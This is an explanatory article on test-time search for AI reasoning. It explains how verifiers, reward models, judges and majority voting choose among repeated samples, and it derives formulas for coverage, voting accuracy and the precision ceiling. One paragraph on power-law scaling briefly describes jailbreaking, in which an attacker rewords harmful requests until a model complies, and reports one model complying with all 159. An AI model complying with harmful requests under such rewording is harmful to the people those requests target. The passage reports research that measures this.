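# How the scorer limits test-time search: verifiers, reward signals and repeated sampling in AI reasoning

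## How a reasoning pipeline samples, scores and selects

Test-time search is a group of methods for improving an AI model's answers by using more computation when the model runs. In the simplest form, the model attempts the same problem many times and submits one of the attempts. Language models generate text partly at random, so a model that fails on one attempt may solve the problem on the next. Because a new problem has no answer key, a scoring function is used to choose among the attempts. Scoring functions make mistakes, which limit how much the extra attempts can help.

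In 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues trained an early scoring model of this kind for mathematical word problems. By 2025, AI systems working in ordinary language had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world championship for school pupils. Some of them did this by writing, checking and revising many proofs.

### One pipeline from start to finish

Given a problem, a language model, called the generator, draws N candidates, each a complete attempt such as a worked answer, a program or a proof. A scorer labels or grades every candidate, and a selection rule uses the results to produce a single submission. During selection, the pipeline has no access to the ground truth, meaning whether the submission is correct.

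*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with all of these parts, which NVIDIA researchers entered in the 2026 IMO. In the first round, three versions of one NVIDIA language model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, wrote 384 proofs of each problem. Each version made 16 attempts under each of eight prompts, which suggested different strategies, such as looking for a counterexample. Two of the versions then acted as judges and each graded every proof eight times, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with small gaps and 0 for a failure. A proof passed only if all 16 grades were 1. If no proof passed, the system took up to 16 of the best ones, attached the judges' criticisms and asked for 192 revisions. It could repeat this until the eighth round. At most three finalists remained for each problem. All three versions graded these afresh, 48 times per proof, on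 the olympiad's scale of 0 to 7, and the proof with the highest average went to the official graders.

The graders gave the system 30 points out of 42, one more than the gold medal required. It earned full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6, where no proof had passed the 16 grades and the system submitted the best one it had. Its own judges had estimated the total at about 32. After the contest, the team had a separate jury of three models from other companies grade the proofs, and its total was also about 32. The overestimate came entirely from Problems 3 and 6.

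### What each kind of scorer has to go on

A proof checker takes a formal statement and a formal proof, and accepts the proof if every step follows by the rules of the logic. The best-known one in AI work is Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, class proof checkers as oracles, scorers that never accept a wrong candidate. That is fair for the formal statement, but somebody has to translate the problem into that statement first, which can introduce errors. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean cannot establish whether a statement "is the intended statement". *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) points out that software engineers met the same limit earlier, since a proof that a program meets its specification is only as useful as the specification.

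Errors in translating mathematics into Lean can be easy to miss. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) takes the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (roughly, a closed and bounded one) attains its maximum. A faulty Lean version replaces "there is a point" with "for every point", so it says only that for each point there is some point where the function is at least as high. This is true of any function, since the two points can be the same. Automatic translation pipelines let the faulty version through. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes a way to catch some of these errors by taking problems with exactly one right answer and checking whether Lean accepts proofs of two different ones. If it does, the translated statement must be wrong. Among statements that openly available models had translated, Lean accepted at least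 one answer for 46% and two different answers for 5.4%.

Unit tests run a candidate program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones, so they can miss errors that occur only on other inputs. One exercise in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, is to return the positive numbers in a list. Stroebl and colleagues found a solution that turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers, but it failed a larger set that included decimals.

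An answer matcher compares a candidate's final answer with a reference answer. The one in *Omni-R1* (2026) looks for a marker such as "Final Answer:", extracts the answer and tries to match it as a number, then as an algebraic expression, then as text. It doesn't check the reasoning, so a lucky guess passes. A matcher can also reject a correct answer because of how it is written. V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, give the example of "2 hours" and "120 minutes", and *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) reports a script that rejected f(x) = 2x because the model had drawn a box around it. Some researchers therefore use a language model to compare the answers. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), for example, uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both kinds of matcher need a reference answer, so they are useful for benchmarks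 and training but not for problems that nobody has solved.

A reward model is a neural network trained on labelled examples to assign a numerical score to a candidate, given the text of the problem and the candidate but no reference answer. It does not run code or check logic, and how well its score tracks correctness depends on how closely the candidate resembles those examples. Most reward models score the finished answer, but a process reward model scores each step, so it can also score an unfinished solution.

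A general-purpose language model can act as a judge, scoring solutions without special training. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) gave 37 models a problem and a proposed solution, let them reason in writing, and had them finish with "correct" or "incorrect". A judge works from the same text as a reward model. It may also share the generator's misconceptions, which is the most likely explanation for what happened on Problems 3 and 6.

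When a model judges answers by grading them, the way the grade is calculated affects which answer is selected. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) had a model compare a right and a wrong attempt at speeding up a database query. With whole-number grades from 1 to 5, the two attempts tied in 88 of 100 runs and the right one led in the other 12. Averaging the five grades, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, removed all the ties. The right attempt then led in 69 runs, but the wrong one led in 31, which it never did with whole-number grades. Breaking the original ties by coin toss would have picked the right attempt about 56 times, so averaging gained about 13 correct picks from removing 88 ties.

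Majority voting, the scorer that needs the least compute, submits the final answer that the most candidates reached. It doesn't use the problem itself, and it works only when answers are short enough to compare. When the generator's most frequent answer is wrong, sampling more candidates only makes that answer more likely to win.

"Scorer" is the neutral word for everything in this list. Researchers use "verifier" and "reward model" loosely for nearly all of it. V and colleagues write that verifiers "serve as reward models". Stroebl and colleagues reserve "verification" for accepting or rejecting each candidate on its own and call the comparison of candidates "ranking", but they acknowledge that rankers are often called verifiers too. Kwok and colleagues distinguish a judge from a verifier, and a few pages later use their verifier as a "trajectory reward model".

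The kind of output a scorer returns matters more than its name. An accept-or-reject scorer returns a yes or a no, and the pipeline can submit the first candidate to get a yes. A graded scorer returns a number, so the pipeline can submit the highest-scoring of N candidates (best-of-N) or draw candidates one at a time until a score passes a threshold (rejection sampling). The NVIDIA system combined the two kinds, using a yes-or-no panel to stop the search and an average grade to rank the finalists.

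### Counting a scorer's errors

Suppose a generator is right 10% of the time and produces 1,000 candidates, 100 correct and 900 wrong. An accept-or-reject scorer accepts 90% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Rejected | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of correct candidates that the scorer accepts, 90 out of 100, or 0.9. The false positive rate is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts, 45 out of 900, or 0.05. Precision is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, 90 out of 135, or two thirds. In the notation of conditional probability:

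- true positive rate = P(accepted | correct)
- false positive rate = P(accepted | wrong)
- precision = P(correct | accepted)

A third of the candidates the scorer accepts here are wrong, even though it rejects 95% of wrong candidates, because wrong candidates outnumber correct ones nine to one. Precision therefore depends on both the scorer and the generator. If only 10 of the 1,000 candidates were correct, the same scorer would accept 9 correct and about 50 wrong ones, and its precision would drop to about 15%.

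A scorer's two possible errors, accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one, are rarely equally harmful. Moshkov and colleagues checked their 16-grade panel on 300 proofs, using the outside jury's verdicts as a proxy for the ground truth. The panel had accepted 1.1% of the wrong proofs and rejected 81.3% of the correct ones, a true positive rate below 0.19. Moshkov and colleagues wanted a strict panel because a wrong acceptance ends the search on a bad proof, while a wrong rejection mostly adds time, since the proof stays in the pool for revision and can still become the submission.

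Papers use "false positive rate" to mean different things, so their figures may not be comparable. Some use it for the share of *accepted* candidates that are wrong. In the table, that share is 45 out of 135, or 33%, while the false positive rate, measured over wrong candidates, is 5%. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) defines the rate over wrong candidates in its formulas but uses the same label in a table for the share of accepted candidates that are wrong. In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026), a false positive is a signal from the scorer to abandon a partial solution that could still have succeeded.

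Confusing the share of passing programs that are wrong with the share of wrong programs that pass can reverse a finding. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker generators had more wrong programs among those that passed a set of tests. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that wrong programs from stronger generators passed more often, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early chatbot, to 31% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of the earlier result, although the two trends run in opposite directions.

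A stronger generator's mistakes can be harder to catch even though a smaller share of its accepted programs are wrong. Suppose the tests accept every correct program and accept wrong ones at Iyengar's two rates, and each generator writes 1,000 programs. A weak generator that is right 10% of the time produces 100 correct programs, and about 14 of its 900 wrong ones are accepted, so 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. A strong generator that is right 90% of the time produces 900 correct programs, and 31 of its 100 wrong ones are accepted, so 3% of its accepted programs are wrong.

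### Coverage and selection

A pipeline succeeds if some candidate is correct and the selection rule picks a correct one. Iyengar writes this as a product:

P(success) = P(a correct candidate exists) × P(a correct candidate is chosen | one exists)

Coverage, or pass@N, is the probability that at least one of N candidates is correct. It depends on the generator and on N, not on the scorer. The scorer's errors affect the other factor, selection. On MATH, a set of competition problems, coverage for a small Llama model from Meta reached 98% with enough samples, while the accuracy of majority voting stayed near 43%. Dividing the accuracy by the coverage gives a selection factor of about 0.44, which means that voting chose a wrong answer on more than half of the problems for which the model had produced a correct one.

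However, a high selection factor can overstate how much a scorer helps. Kwok and colleagues drew five attempts per task from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A single attempt succeeded 83.1% of the time, coverage was 92.1%, and their scorer's choices succeeded on 86.5% of tasks. The selection factor was therefore 0.94, but choosing one of the five at random would have given 0.90, because on many tasks most of the attempts succeeded. The scorer recovered 3.4 of the nine percentage points between a single attempt's success rate and coverage.

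*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares selection rules only on problems whose 32 candidates include both a correct and an incorrect one, which leaves out the problems where every rule does equally well. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, majority voting chose wrongly on 24.7% of the remaining problems and a learned scorer on 3.1%. Both chose from the same candidates, so the difference is due entirely to selection.

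### Searching with a fixed generator, and training it

A score can rank candidates or supervise training, as *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) notes. Kwok and colleagues used their score both to choose among finished attempts and to supplement the reward while training a small model on MATH. The model reached the same accuracy in about 10% fewer training steps.

In test-time search, the generator's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed. The NVIDIA team trained two of its three model versions before the contest and did not change them during it. With a fixed generator and a fixed prompt, the ten-thousandth attempt comes from the same distribution as the first, so wrong candidates that the scorer accepts keep appearing at a steady rate. The rate does not stay steady if the generator is trained on the scorer's output, because each update makes the kinds of candidate that scored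 well more common, including wrong ones.

Rounds of revision fall somewhere in between. The NVIDIA models' weights did not change during the contest, but the judges' criticisms went into the prompts, so the candidates depended on the scorer from the second round on.

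## What more attempts buy under different pass-or-fail rules

Whether extra attempts help depends on what counts as success. Suppose a generator attempts a problem five times, and each attempt independently has probability p of being right. The table gives the chance of success when at least one attempt, a majority, or all five must be right.

| Success rate of one attempt (p) | At least one of five right | At least three of five right | All five right |
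|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

Suppose a single attempt is right with probability p, where p is either 0.6 or 0.4. If at least one attempt must be right, five attempts succeed more often than one at both values of p. If all five must be right, they succeed far less often than one. If a majority must be right, five attempts raise the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.68 but lower it from 0.4 to 0.32.

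One right attempt is enough when a perfect scorer can pick it out. When the pipeline has no scorer and submits the most common answer, the right answer has to appear more often than any wrong one. Every attempt has to be right when each is a separate use of the system, as when a company runs a model on thousands of invoices and nobody checks the results.

### When one right attempt is enough

An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. Subtracting this from 1 gives the coverage:

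coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.1, as in the running example, coverage is 65% after 10 attempts and 99% after 44. Reaching 99% takes roughly 4.6/p attempts, so a harder problem with p = 0.01 needs about 460 and one with p = 0.001 needs about 4,600. If p is zero, coverage stays at zero regardless of the number of attempts.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which holds when the generator and the prompt stay fixed. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) checked this on released data from a small Llama model that had attempted each of 500 MATH problems 256 times in each of five sessions. Each problem's success rate barely changed between sessions.

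Researchers do not know p, so they estimate coverage from a limited number of attempts. Putting the observed share of correct attempts into the formula gives too low a figure on average. Suppose p is 0.5, so that true coverage at two attempts is 0.75, and a researcher estimates it from two attempts. A quarter of the time both fail, and the estimate is 0. Half the time one succeeds, and the estimate is 1 − 0.5², or 0.75. A quarter of the time both succeed, and the estimate is 1. On average, the estimate is 0.625.

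Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the correction that most later work uses. (The paper introduced Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, along with HumanEval.) The researcher generates n attempts, where n is at least k, and counts the correct ones, c. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one correct attempt:

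pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only wrong attempts. In the example above, the three estimates become 0, 1 and 1, and their average is 0.75, the correct value. The Codex team generated 200 attempts per problem to estimate coverage at up to 100 attempts.

The best temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's text is, also depends on the rule. For one of the smaller Codex models, a temperature of 0.2 gave the best results on a single attempt, and 0.8 gave the best coverage at 100 attempts. At the higher temperature, each attempt is less likely to be right, but the attempts vary more, so a large batch is more likely to include a right one.

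In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage on a much larger scale. Two Llama 3 models made 10,000 attempts at each problem in four sets: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH, MiniF2F-MATH (competition problems stated in Lean) and CodeContests (competitive programming). A DeepSeek model made 250 attempts to fix each bug in SWE-bench Lite, a set of user-reported bugs in real software. The team also ran smaller models on MATH and CodeContests.

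| Model and task | Coverage at one attempt | Coverage at the largest number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 27% | 98.4% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |

These models are now well outdated, but the shape of their curves guided later work. Coverage rose smoothly as the number of attempts grew ten-thousandfold, and the weakest models often had the largest proportional gains. The exception was on CodeContests, where none of the eight Pythia models solved a single problem in 10,000 attempts.

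Several cheap attempts could also cost less than one expensive attempt. At the prices of the time, five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model covered 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for about $11 in total. A single attempt per bug solved 24.0% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Why unequal problems slow the average down

The coverage formula holds for a single problem, and applying it to the average success rate on a whole benchmark overestimates coverage. Chen, Tworek and colleagues show three example problems from HumanEval that Codex solves in one attempt with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The average is 0.36, and if all three problems had that probability, ten attempts would reach 99% coverage. With the actual probabilities, ten attempts bring the easiest problem to nearly 100%, the middle one to 84% and the hardest to 5%, which averages 63%. Extra attempts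 add little on the easiest problem because the first usually succeeds, and ten are far too few for the hardest.

Bay and Yearick prove that, for any spread of difficulty, average coverage at two or more attempts is lower than it would be if the problems were all equally hard and the average success rate were the same. In the extreme case, a generator solves a tenth of the problems on every attempt and never solves the rest, so its average success rate is 10% and its coverage stays at 10% however many attempts it makes.

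Coverage predicted from the average success rate can be far too high on real benchmarks. Iyengar used Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attempts on 128 MATH problems, where the average success rate is 27%. If all the problems were equally hard, coverage after ten attempts would be 96%, but the measured success rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. After 10,000 attempts, however, it had solved 126 of the 128.

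On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks by a constant factor with each new attempt, which is exponential decay. But Brown and colleagues found that the shortfall in the benchmark average, measured as the negative logarithm of coverage, often falls much more slowly. It roughly follows a power law, in proportion to N^(−b), where N is the number of attempts and b is a constant. Halving the failures takes a fixed number of extra attempts under exponential decay, but under a power law it requires multiplying the number of attempts, by 2 if b is 1 and by 16 if b is 0.25.

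*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows how failure rates that fall exponentially on each problem can produce a power law across a benchmark. A problem with success rate p has a (1 − p)^N chance of remaining unsolved after N independent attempts. If the problems' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of that chance is 1/(N + 1), so 9 attempts leave 10% of the problems unsolved on average, and 99 leave 1%. The easier problems tend to be solved first, and those that remain have increasingly low success rates, so each further gain takes more attempts.

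Under mild technical conditions, average coverage follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1). A smaller b means that more problems are concentrated near zero and coverage improves more slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues found exponential decay on each of 128 MATH problems and a power law in their average. They found the same pattern in jailbreaking, where an attacker rewords a harmful request until a model complies. Llama 3 8B was the exception. It complied with all 159 harmful requests within the attacker's budget, so it had no group of very hard cases, and its curve fell faster than any power law, as the theory predicts.

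Because the exponent comes from the distribution of success rates, researchers can estimate it without running the full number of attempts. On synthetic data, fitting that distribution gave forecasts as good as extending the curve directly, using a hundredth to a ten-thousandth of the computation. The lowest success rates matter most to the forecast, but they are also the hardest to measure. With 100 attempts per problem, rates of 0.001 and 0.00001 both look like zero, so the forecast relies on an assumed shape for that part of the distribution. The exponent also depends partly on the benchmark. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common because benchmark designers deliberately choose problems with a wide range of difficulty.

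Unequal difficulty also limits how much repeated attempts reveal about a model's average score. Bay and Yearick borrow a formula from survey statistics, where interviewing ten members of one household is less informative than interviewing ten strangers:

effective number of attempts = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

ρ is the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same problem, with the problem picked at random from the benchmark. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH it was 0.48. The effective number of attempts cannot exceed 1/ρ, about 2.1, however large n becomes. Ten thousand attempts at one problem therefore estimate the benchmark average about as precisely as one attempt at each of two problems, so a more precise average requires more problems.

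### When the most common answer wins

Majority voting is actually a plurality vote, in which the most common answer wins even if it has less than half the votes. This matters because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If 30% of attempts reach the right answer and the rest are spread over dozens of wrong ones, the right answer wins easily. In the small Llama model's MATH attempts, the right answer had more than half the votes on 20% of problems but was the most common answer on 45%.

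As the number of votes grows, each answer's share approaches the probability that the generator produces it, so the most probable answer eventually wins, whether or not it is right. Bay and Yearick and *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) both prove this from the law of large numbers. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, give two examples from AVERITEC, a set of factual claims with four possible verdicts. On one claim, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 reached the right verdict 67% of the time, so a large vote is almost always right. On another, it reached the right verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so a vote among 100 attempts would be right about 1% of the time.

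For questions with only two possible answers, Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, starts from an exact formula for the effect of extra votes. Going from 2n + 1 votes to 2n + 3 changes the probability of a correct result by

C(2n + 1, n + 1) × [p(1 − p)]^(n + 1) × (2p − 1)

Two more votes can change the result only if the right answer was ahead or behind by one. They raise the success rate when p is above one half and lower it when p is below, because the formula's last factor is positive in the first case and negative in the second. At p = 0.6, the success rate rises from 0.6 with one vote to 0.648 with three and 0.683 with five. The middle factor, p(1 − p), is largest when p is near one half, so extra votes keep changing the success rate on close questions long after they have stopped making much difference on others.

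With majority voting, accuracy on a mixed set of questions can rise and then fall as votes are added. Suppose 60% of the questions are easy, with p = 0.85, and 40% are hard, with p = 0.4. Accuracy is 0.67 with one vote per question and rises to 0.71 with five, because accuracy on the easy questions improves quickly. After that, it has little room to improve, while accuracy on the hard questions keeps falling. With 101 votes, overall accuracy is 0.61, lower than with a single attempt.

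Chen, Davis and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in real data when they had GPT-3.5 judge 500 AVERITEC claims, using 2 to 1,000 votes per claim. More votes raised accuracy on claims where the right verdict was the most common one and lowered it on the others. Accuracy still declined when a model first discarded the verdicts it judged wrong, because the vote then converges on the most common remaining verdict, which can also be wrong.

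They also fitted a curve to a few vote counts and used it to predict the rest, with good results on AVERITEC. Liu's analysis shows that such forecasts always depend on assumptions about the mix of questions. Consider three sets of two-answer questions on which a single attempt is right 75% of the time. If the model has a 75% chance of being right on every question, accuracy approaches 100% as votes are added. If it is always right on three quarters of the questions and always wrong on the rest, accuracy stays at 75%. If it is always right on 58% of them and has a 40% chance on each of the others, accuracy falls toward 58%. Liu proves that data with J attempts per question determine the accuracy of votes of up to J attempts, but do not in general determine the accuracy of larger votes without further assumptions.

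On most benchmarks voting still beats a single attempt, because it improves more questions than it makes worse. It raised accuracy from about 27% to 45% for the small Llama model on MATH, and from 77% to 87% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K. On MATH, nearly all of the gain came within the first 64 attempts. Accuracy then levels off far below coverage, because a right answer that turns up once in several thousand attempts counts toward coverage but cannot win a vote.

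Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing an answer from the same MATH attempts: a majority vote, the highest grade from a reward model, and a vote weighted by those grades. All three levelled off at around 100 attempts. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct attempt) rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, while the largest gain in the share answered correctly by any of the three methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

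Weighted voting did somewhat better in Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*. The method adds up the scorer's grades for all the candidates that reached the same answer, and submits the answer with the highest total. The scorer was a small reward model that added about 2% to the cost of generating the candidates. With 32 candidates per problem, the percentages of correct answers were:

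| Selection rule | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Highest grade | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Plain vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Weighted vote | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |

AIME is an American school mathematics competition, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. Weighted voting scored between 0.5 and 2.2 percentage points higher than the plain vote. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so 2.2 points is less than one problem, but the gain appeared on all four sets.

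A weighted vote also converges as the number of candidates grows, on the answer with the highest product of frequency and average grade. For the right answer to beat a more common wrong one, the ratio of their average grades must exceed the ratio by which the wrong answer is more frequent. On the hard AVERITEC claim, where 56% of candidates gave the wrong verdict and 34% gave the right one, the right verdict would need an average grade at least 1.65 times as high. If the scorer's grades differ by less than that, more votes make the wrong verdict more certain to win, just as they do without a scorer.

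### When every attempt has to be right

If each attempt has probability p of being right, the probability that N independent attempts are all right is p^N, which falls as N grows. A system that is right 99.9% of the time has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 uses without an error. Here N is the number of times people rely on the system, so increasing it doesn't help. Search within each use can still help. If sampling and selecting raised the success rate of each use from 90% to 99%, the chance of 20 correct uses in a row would rise from 12% to 82%.

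*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to 18 recent models. Its benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants, and every model answered every question six times. To estimate the chance that k attempts at a question are all correct, the paper uses the counterpart of the coverage estimator, C(c, k) / C(n, k), where c is the number of correct answers in n attempts. This is the share of groups of k attempts that contain only correct ones. A model that answers a question correctly in five of six attempts gets a full score for coverage at four attempts, but only one third when all four must be correct.

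The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. They scored 94% to 98% when they had to be right on all four attempts at the same question, and averaged 86% when they had to be right on all 16 attempts at a family of four questions, four per question. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single attempt and 29.4 points behind when all 16 attempts had to be right.

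A rule that requires only one success hides these differences. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the 18 models, was right 69% of the time on a single attempt and got all 16 attempts right for 19% of families. But it got at least one of the 16 right for 99% of families, compared with 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra. This comparison favors the weaker model because one success on the easiest of a family's four questions is enough. With four attempts at the same question, Flash-Lite got at least one right 84% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

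Unequal difficulty among questions raises the score under this rule but lowers coverage. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread evenly over the questions, its single-attempt rate of 97.8% would give it a 70% chance of 16 right answers in a row. It scored 92.4% because its errors fall on a small number of questions, so only a few families fail. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six attempts, and the other half came from questions that it sometimes got right. Voting could fix some of the second half, since an answer that a model reaches five times out of six would win almost every vote, but it would not help with questions that the model always gets wrong.

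The scores do not show how often models fail at everyday tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of their trial models had got wrong. The rule is also hard on people. Four people answered each original question, and all four were right on 86 of the 136, or 63%. (They were four different people, however, so this does not measure how consistent any one of them was.)

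### What a pass-or-fail score leaves out

All of these rules count an attempt as either right or wrong, with no credit for partial success. The NVIDIA system's two points for Problems 3 and 6 would be ignored. In 40% of the cases where a model failed a question in *Humanity's First Exam*, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, but it scored the same as a nonsensical answer. Pass-or-fail scoring is reasonable for a program that has to work, but it discards most of the evidence for comparing weak generators. Almost no model could solve the problems in APPS, an earlier programming benchmark, so the share of problems solved was too low to measure reliably, and its developers also reported the share of unit tests that each program passed.

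Pass-or-fail scores also give full credit for lucky guesses and for right answers reached by wrong reasoning. Requiring only one success makes this worse. A generator that guesses at random on four-option questions is right 25% of the time, but its coverage at ten attempts is 94%. If it had to be right in four attempts out of four, it would succeed 0.4% of the time. Guessing can also raise coverage on open-ended questions. A generator that guesses among 1,000 equally likely answers has coverage of 63% after 1,000 attempts and more than 99.9% after 10,000. Some of Pythia-160M's 57% coverage on MATH may come from guessing, since Brown and colleagues checked only the final answers.

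Coverage figures mainly leave out the work of choosing among attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues point out that pass@k is the success rate of a system whose scorer already knows the tests. They also measured performance without such a scorer. A version of Codex solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem, and its coverage at 100 attempts was 77.5%. When the team submitted only the attempt to which the model had given the highest average probability per token (a word or piece of a word), it solved 44.5%, recovering about a sixth of the gap.

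Coverage can therefore overstate the performance a user would get. Brown and colleagues compare the DeepSeek model's 56% on SWE-bench Lite with 43% for the best system of the time. But that system submitted one fix per bug, while the DeepSeek model got credit if any of 250 fixes passed the tests that decide the score. Those tests come from the developers' repair, so someone facing a new bug would not have them. Lean proofs are the main exception. The checker works just as well on a theorem nobody has proved, so coverage there is close to what a user would get, provided the formal statement is right.

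With an ordinary scorer, coverage soon exceeds the pipeline's accuracy. In the running example, coverage is 99% after 44 attempts, but a third of the candidates the scorer accepts are wrong, so a pipeline that submits one of them is right at most two thirds of the time.

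## Accept-or-reject scorers and the precision ceiling

Suppose a pipeline draws candidates one at a time and submits the first that the scorer accepts. The generator's success rate p and the scorer's true positive rate t and false positive rate f determine how often the pipeline succeeds. In the running example, p = 0.1, t = 0.9 and f = 0.05.

### Deriving the success formula

Each draw can end in three ways. With probability tp, the candidate is correct and the scorer accepts it. With probability f(1 − p), the candidate is wrong and the scorer accepts it anyway. Otherwise the scorer rejects the candidate, and the pipeline draws another. It helps to name two quantities:

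a = tp

s = tp + f(1 − p)

Here a is the probability that a candidate is correct and the scorer accepts it, and s is the probability that the scorer accepts a candidate, whether or not it is correct. In the running example, a is 0.09 and s is 0.135.

To submit a correct answer on attempt k, the pipeline needs k − 1 rejections, which have probability (1 − s)^(k − 1), and then an accepted correct candidate, which has probability a. Adding up the possibilities over N attempts gives

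success = a + a(1 − s) + a(1 − s)² + … + a(1 − s)^(N − 1)

Each term is the previous one multiplied by 1 − s, so this is a geometric series, and it sums to

success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor, a/s, is the precision, and it does not depend on N. The second factor is the probability that the scorer accepts at least one of the N candidates, which approaches 1 as N grows. The probability of success therefore rises toward a/s but cannot exceed it, so a/s is called the precision ceiling.

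| Attempts | Coverage | Correct submission | Wrong submission | No submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

Going from 10 attempts to 50 raises coverage by 34 percentage points but success by only 16. The extra attempts produce submissions for cases that had none, and a third of those submissions are wrong.

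Iyengar, who uses the formula to plan budgets, proves that it also holds when the pipeline draws all N candidates first and picks an accepted one at random, which is equivalent to shuffling the candidates and taking the first accepted one. If the scorer accepts nothing, the formula counts the run as a failure. Submitting a rejected candidate instead would help very little, since only about 1% of those in the running example are correct.

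With few attempts, a flawed scorer does almost as well as one that never accepts a wrong candidate. Iyengar shows that the difference in success rate is at most N times f. In the running example, five attempts succeed 34% of the time, compared with 38% if f were zero and t stayed at 0.9. With 50 attempts, the figures are 67% and 99%. A trial with only a few attempts per problem therefore reveals little about how well the scorer will do with many.

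### How each kind of error moves the ceiling

The ceiling is easier to work with as odds, meaning the number of correct submissions for each wrong one:

odds at the ceiling = (p / (1 − p)) × (t / f)

The first part comes from the generator and the second from the scorer. In the running example they are 1/9 and 18, so their product is 2, meaning two correct submissions for each wrong one.

| Case | p | t | f | t / f | Ceiling |
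|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 18 | 0.67 |
| False positive rate halved | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.025 | 36 | 0.80 |
| True positive rate halved | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 9 | 0.50 |
| Harder problem | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 18 | 0.15 |

Harder problems need a much better scorer to reach the same precision. Raising the ceiling to 90% requires t/f to be 81 at p = 0.1 and 891 at p = 0.01. If t is 0.9, the scorer can accept at most about 1.1% of wrong candidates in the first case and 0.1% in the second.

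If f is zero, missing a correct answer only adds attempts, because the generator can always produce another. In that case a equals s and the ceiling is 1, whatever t is. Halving t from 0.9 to 0.45 in the running example would then raise the number of attempts needed for 99% success from 49 to about 100. If f is above zero, the pipeline may miss a correct answer and accept a wrong one before it sees another correct one. Halving t then lowers the ceiling exactly as much as doubling f.

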